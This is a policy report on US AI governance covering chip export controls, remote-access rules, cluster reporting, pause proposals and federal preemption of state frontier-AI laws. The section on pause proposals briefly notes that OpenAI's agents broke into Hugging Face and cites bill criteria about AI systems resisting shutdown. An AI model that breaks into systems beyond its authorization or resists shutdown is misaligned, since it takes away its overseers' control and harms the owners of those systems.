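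ARI's plan gives officials more options. They could examine the company, tighten its reporting duties, or use the findings when they next update the mandatory safety standards for all developers. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false filings but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and they could correct honest mistakes without penalty. That protection matters because the companies that measure their own automation most carefully will also have the most alarming figures to report.

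## Controls on chips, cloud computing and large training runs

Officials mostly have to trust companies' reports about training and internal use, but hardware is easier to check independently. The US already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The US does not limit how much computing an American company can use to train a model.

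### Why hardware is a point of control

Anyone with access to a training method or model weights can copy them, but somebody has to make, ship and install a chip. Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of those sold on the open market, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over many chips made abroad because they were made with American software and equipment.

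Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The power company knows about a customer of that size, and satellites can photograph the building. But from outside, a cluster that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions.

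### How an export license works

An exporter applies to BIS for a license with details of the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Commerce reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can approve it, reject it or attach conditions. Under a review policy called "presumption of denial," officials reject most applications, while under case-by-case review they weigh each one. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that wants to resell controlled chips to China also needs a license.

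BIS scores chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP but more memory. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

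BIS first restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), companies headquartered in China have also needed a license since November 2023 for chips they receive outside China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced a licensing system for the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries:

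| Group | Access to advanced US chips |
|---|---|
| The US and 18 allies | Unlimited for most buyers |
| 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, plus Macau | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Everyone else | License or exception required, with a default limit of 790 million TPP per country |

The 790 million TPP limit equals about 50,000 H100s. At roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A country in the third group could have trained a frontier model but would have struggled to keep up with a company that had 500,000 chips. Countries that made security commitments to the US could have received limits up to twice as high.

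The rule also required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. Industry and several allied governments had protested the rule. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to publish one. The replacement deleted the control on model weights and the country groups.

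### The H200 decision

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X (Loveless, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, 2026). The US government would get 25% of the revenue. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) lists a 50% volume cap and third-party testing among the conditions. The cap depended on how many chips the seller supplied to US customers.

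Supporters argued that strict license terms could protect security without handing the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Critics in both parties expected the chips to help China's military and its AI companies.

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, used a power in the export control law to publish the licensing records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26% of the request. Some of the approvals were:

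| Buyer | Chips approved by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 |
| Didi | About 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000, of about 950,000 requested |
| Baidu and BYD together | 47,000 |

The committee stressed that BIS had approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. Eastland and Ford pointed out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but that the Pentagon formally added Alibaba only in June 2026, after the approval.

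The records marked the approved orders "not shipped," according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Nvidia then made $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, Eastland and Ford reported. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The government's 25% share of those sales would be $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China.

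The approvals could have made a much bigger difference. If 880,000 of these chips worked together at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. In practice, the buyers would have split up the chips and used many to run existing models.

### Smuggling

There is good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese users, but much less evidence about how many. Shipments across a border are not the only evidence to look for, because Chinese companies can also use chips through a middleman abroad. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than any the US has approved for China, were found in a data center used by China Telecom.

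The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times investigation cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology.

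By then, US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Huang had admitted to an affair with her. He resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. The affair made many lawmakers less willing to rely on Nvidia's assurances, though it doesn't prove that the company helped smugglers. Mast's committee also says some of Nvidia's license requests involved possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

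### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracker or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

One way to check a location is to time a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

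d = 100t kilometers

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of that server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but can't make it appear closer than it is.

The method can't tell whether a chip in northern Vietnam has moved a short distance into China. A skilled thief might extract the secret key and use it to answer from a different machine. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, officials learn that it is missing but not where it went. A missing chip could also be broken or in storage, so somebody has to visit the data center and check.

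The Semiconductor Industry Association has objected to the requirement, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This makes it much harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when the data center cooperates. Smugglers won't cooperate, so the tracking's resistance to tampering still needs testing.

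The privacy objection to tracking is that it would show the US government where foreign companies keep their computing power and how much they have. Customers could worry about commercial secrets, even though data center chips don't reveal individuals' movements as phones do. They might also fear that a channel for location checks could later carry an order to switch the chips off, or give hackers a way in. In July 2025, after US lawmakers called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips.

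These risks depend on the design. A chip's signed reply to a timed message reveals its rough location and nothing about the customer's data. Software that also reads how busy the chips are, or accepts commands, is much more intrusive. Congress could address most of the concern by limiting the requirement to location and banning any remote off switch.

### What the defense bill contains

Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3. Negotiators had not yet released the text, both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the White House could ask for changes.

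| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China, including by foreign companies |

Lawmakers had also circulated language from the BLADE Act (S. 5252), but Eastland does not list it among the measures that leaders approved.

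MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its own version of the defense bill in July by 219 to 206. That version would create a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It had no comparable chip controls, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so the three measures depend on the final negotiations.

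The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed a great deal since Mast introduced it. The original bill would have required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could have blocked a sale by passing a joint resolution. House Foreign Affairs approved the bill 42 to 2 in January. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the activist Laura Loomer complained it would give Congress "veto power" over chip exports. She exaggerated, because the president could have vetoed the resolution.

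The new version bans the most advanced chips outright. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 could end in June 2028, while Trump is still president. Under either account, H200 sales could apparently continue case by case.

The MATCH Act is meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the government would then have to apply controls to foreign companies' sales. An earlier version banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist.

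In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a different measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. It would have required companies to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China. The White House has less reason to fight this time, since Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips out of China, and Nvidia says it is open to some limits.

### Renting chips abroad

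Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve this market.

BIS released an interim rule on the practice in mid-November 2026, effective November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

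An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is 758 H100s, by National Law Review's calculation. The main requirements work like this:

1. The exporter asks the data center how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them.
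2. If the data center can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt.
3. The exporter adds up computing power across data centers that work together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.
4. If the data center later takes on enough Chinese customers to exceed the limit, it needs a license of its own, even for chips it already has.

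Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can cut off an owner's supply of new chips even where it can't easily inspect the data center, as in Malaysia.

The 12 million TPP threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low. At 40% of full speed, a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But it can run existing models for many users or adapt a downloaded one, and the rule is meant to cover running models as well as training them.

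BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips to recommend videos, but it would break the rule if it also trained a chatbot on them. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Because the same chips can do both jobs, BIS depends on the operator to notice if they are used for anything else.

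Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license for advanced chips because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exception for approved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips and have them made at foreign factories. Nvidia said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business."

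### Does BIS have the authority?

The export control law covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents computing time receives none of these. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency explicit power over remote access. The House passed that bill 369 to 22, according to Introl, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS can impose every part of the new rule.

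BIS has a stronger case for regulating the sale of chips to a data center, which involves a physical export, than for regulating a data center that already owns the chips and changes customers. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, although the chips haven't moved and the same company still has them.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were always illegal. A 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this covered any data center where such a company had remote use of more than 50% of the computing power, and that violators should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable." Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services have a reasonable complaint.

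The two tests can give different results. A Malaysian data center with 10,000 H100s that rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies would pass the 50% test. It would also meet a condition Nvidia set in November, that 51% of a data center's business must come from non-Chinese companies. But 4,900 H100s amount to about 78 million TPP, more than six times the new limit, so the data center would need a license to continue.

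The AI OVERWATCH Act's remote access provisions could settle much of the legal dispute if they stay in the defense bill. Otherwise, a court may have to decide whether BIS can regulate remote access without new legislation.

### Cloud customers in the United States

The November rule doesn't cover chips in American data centers, because they haven't been exported. So a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia could try to rent some in Virginia.

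In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have left most customers free to train their models, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized it.

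California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered American customers too. Before letting someone use enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
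- be able to shut down the computing resources the customer was using

SB 53 has no such section, so there appears to be no general US rule that requires a cloud company to find out who is training a frontier model on its domestic chips.

Identity checks would reveal little about the largest developers, which own their clusters or rent them under contracts worth billions of dollars. The checks would help most with an unfamiliar customer using a front company. Such a customer could still divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. Providers would need to share some information with one another or the government to detect this, which would further reduce customers' privacy.

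### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese companies' behavior suggests that they are short of chips. Alibaba's suppliers asked to sell it about 950,000 older-generation chips, and other firms rented hardware abroad or apparently used smuggled hardware. The companies would have little reason to seek this hardware if Chinese chips were equally good and plentiful. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading US models is consistent with a shortage, though the gap could also reflect differences in talent, money or data.

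Opponents argue that controls give China's chip industry a protected market. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall, reporting that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts, and the US industry lost customers.

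The satellite comparison is partly valid, but foreign companies had the skills and equipment to build satellites. China still needs foreign machines to make the best chips in large numbers, so the MATCH Act may matter more in the long run than any limit on chip sales. China would probably try to replace Nvidia even if the US lifted every restriction. Its government did not allow H200 purchases until the quarter that ended in July 2026, well after Washington had approved them.

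Counting Huawei's chips also overstates how far China has caught up if each does less work than an H200. If a Huawei chip did half the work of an H200, Huawei's output for those six months would equal 286,000 H200s. At that rate, Huawei would need about 18 months to match the 880,000 chips that BIS approved, so selling them would have relieved China's shortage much faster than Huawei could.

Opponents of controls point out that export sales help Nvidia pay for research. But H200 sales to China made up only about 2.2% of its data center revenue in the quarter to October. An open Chinese market would be worth far more, so controls cost Nvidia more than this, although it has plenty of other customers.

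The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers in the short term and encouraged China's chip industry in the long term. Nobody can observe what China would have done without them, so the size of either effect is uncertain. Chip shortages may also have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient training methods, which they could later use on bigger clusters.

### Clusters and training runs at home

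Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. The time such a cluster needs to train a model is:

t = C / (R × u)

C is the training compute, R is the cluster's maximum speed and u is the share of that speed it achieves. For a model at 10^26 operations, a cluster at the threshold would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full use. At 40%, it would need about 29 days. Other clusters would take:

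| Chips, at 10^15 operations a second each | Days at full use | Days at 40% use | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58 | 145 | No |
| 50,000 | 23 | 58 | No |
| 100,000 | 11.6 | 29 | Yes |
| 500,000 | 2.3 | 5.8 | Yes |

Under Biden's 2023 executive order, a company could train a frontier model in under five months without owning a computing cluster large enough to report, although it still had to report the model. The cluster threshold applied to chips in a single data center, so a company that linked several smaller sites might have avoided it. Trump has since revoked the order, and no federal rule has replaced the cluster reporting requirement.

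Cluster reports would be essential for enforcing a cap on training. If Congress limited training runs to 10^27 operations, a cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilization would need 289 days to exceed the limit, while a cluster of one million would need 29. Inspectors could concentrate on the larger cluster, but they would still have to examine its records to learn whether the chips were training one large model, training several smaller ones or serving customers.

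### Proposals to pause development

No bill with a serious chance of passing would impose a fixed cap of this kind. The closest is the September 2026 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, because it would also pause advanced AI development.

According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Today's models already speed up research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so if one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models already on sale. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could argue that even a very dangerous model was exempt because it shut down when told to.

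Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which targets self-improving models, would include criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Michigan Senate seat in November, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. These proposals restrict what a model can do, so regulators would need good tests as well as counts of chips.

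Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development. It modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and plans to spend at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

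Limits on data centers would slow training indirectly. Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building them, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with AI. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centers, but most of that opposition seems to come from concern about electricity and the environment. Under a moratorium, developers could still train dangerous models on existing clusters, while hospitals or banks might lose new data centers they would have used for ordinary computing.

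A pause on training would target the danger more directly, and companies could keep earning money from their existing models. But chips would continue to improve during the pause. If a company's computing power doubled during a one-year pause, its next training run could be twice as large, and the jump in ability might be harder to manage than two smaller steps. The pause would be worth that risk only if it led to better tests and laws.

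The other main objection to a pause is that Chinese developers would catch up. If they are eight months behind and continue at their present pace, they would catch up eight months into an American pause. If chip controls cut their pace in half, it would take 16 months. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to want strict chip controls, unless they can persuade China to stop as well.

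## Federal override of state laws

Congress or the courts could still undo the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025 the White House and Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted a statute that does so. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill still under discussion, would have overridden much of all three laws in the form in which it was introduced, but one of its sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state rules in place.

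### How federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption.

Under express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute overrides. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for instance, bars states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California banned slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk, and banned sales of the meat. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal act overrode both bans. The justices reasoned that if the sales ban stood, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by framing its rules as sales bans.

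In implied preemption, a court overrides a state law because it conflicts with federal law, even though no clause in the federal statute covers the state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by a driver whose Honda had no airbag, because a state-law duty to install one would have removed that choice.

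Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum and lets states go further. The federal minimum wage works this way. Employers in California have to pay the state's higher wage, but a lower state minimum would not exempt anyone from the federal rate.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

The broadest attempt to override state AI laws, part of the 2025 budget bill, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators cut the ban to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Because the ban was express preemption in a statute, it would have been legally effective, and SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September, would have been unenforceable from the start.

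In November 2025, Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defense bill or pass it separately. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they would try the defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed. By March 2026, House leaders and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Preemption has not become law that way either.

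*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that any statute overriding state AI laws will need votes from both parties. A month earlier, Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had warned that waiting makes preemption harder because states keep passing different laws (*AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

### Executive Order 14365

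Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, soon after the defense bill attempt failed. It told the attorney general to set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose the federal broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks.

The president's order does not itself override any state law. The president can tell government lawyers which cases to bring, but only a judge can strike down a state law, and the lawyers must show that the law violates a federal statute or a part of the Constitution.

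The threat to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws is legally weaker. Congress can attach conditions to money it gives the states if the conditions are clear and related to the program's purpose. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without any condition about AI laws, so a state that lost money could argue that the president had added one himself. But a lawsuit takes time, and a governor who needs the money may prefer to drop an AI bill.

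### The suits against Colorado

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

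The suits therefore left no precedent that the administration could use against other states. They may have helped persuade Colorado's legislators, but it's hard to tell how much, since they had already delayed the original law and were looking for a way to soften it. In any case, a ruling on a discrimination law would have had limited value against SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk.

### The White House framework and the FTC

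On March 20, 2026, the White House published a nonbinding framework for federal legislation. It recommends barring states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon," and from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If Congress enacted these recommendations, they would probably override most of SB 53.

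On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about state laws. Under the statement, a law like the one Colorado had replaced seven weeks earlier would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

Trump's December order asked the FTC to explain when a state law that makes developers alter truthful outputs would force them to deceive consumers, which federal law prohibits. This reasoning seems hard to apply to the frontier laws. A company doesn't deceive consumers by publishing its safety plan and reporting its accidents, and SB 53 itself bans false statements about catastrophic risk.

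A federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the power to issue it. EPIC's July 31 claim to the FTC that the commission has no authority to preempt state law is therefore too broad as a general rule about agencies. But a policy statement is much weaker than a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's stated view that its labeling decisions overrode state lawsuits. Courts would probably treat the FTC's policy statement as one party's opinion.

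### A Republican's bill in Utah

The White House also put pressure on individual legislatures. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, large developers would have had to:

- publish a safety plan
- publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach
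- report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days

Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable." A House committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. The letter did not legally prevent Utah from passing the bill, but the December order may have put some pressure on the state, because a state with an "onerous" law risked losing broadband money.

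It did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. On June 23 he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he is now senator-elect. He says he withdrew the bill and will bring it back in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to require outside audits.

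### The three-year freeze

The June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," including small models as well as frontier ones. Section 121 made exceptions for general laws, common-law lawsuits and rules on what happens once a model is deployed. The restriction would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

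A freeze suspends state laws without repealing them. If it had begun on March 1, 2027, states could have gone back to enforcing their laws on March 1, 2030. The draft's federal audits would have expired the same day that Illinois's audits could have resumed.

The freeze's scope depended on the words "specifically regulating," which no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did with California's ban on pork sales. A state law about chatbots on sale could be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the freeze would almost certainly have covered parts of laws in Texas and Colorado, and possibly Idaho's chatbot safety law. Representative Trahan's own office listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on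 watermarking as covered, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft's definition of deployment also left states some room to regulate. For this section, deploying a model meant making it "available for use," and the definition did not require the user to be outside the company. California could have argued that a model was deployed once the developer's own staff could use it. That reading would have preserved some of SB 53's rules on internal use.

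### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors replaced the freeze when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The exceptions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let states keep:

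1. general laws that don't target AI developers
2. rules for businesses and people who use AI, as long as these put no duties on developers over training, testing or release
3. laws protecting minors
4. rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI

Press accounts sometimes confuse the two provisions. Keith, for example, reports that Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" and said "three years is a lifetime in AI," but the three-year limit was in the June draft. Section 9(b) covers less than the freeze, but it has no end date and would last until Congress changed it.

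The narrower scope won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft's preemption, now backs the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California could keep its training-data and watermarking laws, since neither is about catastrophic risk. If Utah passed HB 286, the federal bill would override its requirements for safety plans and incident reports, but not those for child protection plans and probably not the whistleblowers' right to sue.

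The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it means duties that states create after the federal bill passes, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would all survive, because states have already enacted them. If it means duties beyond those in the federal bill, a state could keep any rule that copied the federal one. The sponsors seem to want neither result, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at all three laws. A judge who gives the text more weight than the summary might disagree. Deleting "new" would make the clause match the summary.

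The incident-reporting clause also covers more than its title suggests. It applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," with catastrophic harm as only one example. Section 9(b) might block a state law requiring companies that make diagnostic AI to report errors that injured patients, and the exception for minors would not help adult patients. Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that courts could apply the clause to safety laws for patients and consumers. Limiting the clause to catastrophic risk, as the bill does for transparency and audits, would address most of that concern.

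The group also objects that preemption would start immediately, while the market for independent verifiers would take years to develop. For audits, the gap is smaller than the group suggests, because no state now requires the kind of assessment that verifiers would do, and the bill's simpler compliance audits would begin within about a year. The gap is more serious for incident reporting. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, developers could stop reporting incidents to the states that day, but the new federal office would have until August 28 to set up its reporting channel. Keeping the state rules in force until the federal ones are ready would close the gap.

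### Trahan's floor

Trahan's November 19 summary of the revised bill calls for "floor preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast. State laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, and the bill would override weaker ones. The details below assume that the other federal duties stay as they were in July.

How much of California's SB 53 would survive depends on whether a judge compares whole laws or individual rules. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, while the July federal bill gives them 72 hours, so California's deadline is weaker. But SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers, which the federal bill does not. A judge comparing individual rules would keep the whistleblower protection and drop the deadline. If the judge compared whole laws, they would have to decide whether SB 53 is more protective overall, which has no obvious answer.

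Illinois's audit requirement would partly survive a rule-by-rule comparison with the federal bill. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $250 million in AI spending each year would need an annual audit in Illinois because its revenue exceeds $500 million. It would not need a federal audit, because its AI spending over three years is $750 million, below the federal bill's $1 billion threshold. The Illinois rule is therefore more protective as applied to that company.

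The next table assumes that courts read section 9(b) as its sponsors intend and compare individual rules under the floor.

| Law | What survives the freeze | What survives section 9(b) | What survives the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower protection; perhaps incident reports on released models and rules on internal use | Whistleblower protection | Whistleblower protection and any stricter rule on safety frameworks |
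| RAISE Act (New York) | Ownership statements; perhaps incident reports on released models | Perhaps ownership statements | Ownership statements and probably the "in detail" standard for frameworks |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Whistleblower protection and ownership statements; perhaps incident reports on released models | Whistleblower protection; perhaps ownership statements | The same, plus audits of companies that escape the federal ones |

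The ownership statements may not survive under section 9(b), because its audit clause mentions "registration." New York's new AI office would survive but have little left to do.

### Industry's case for one standard

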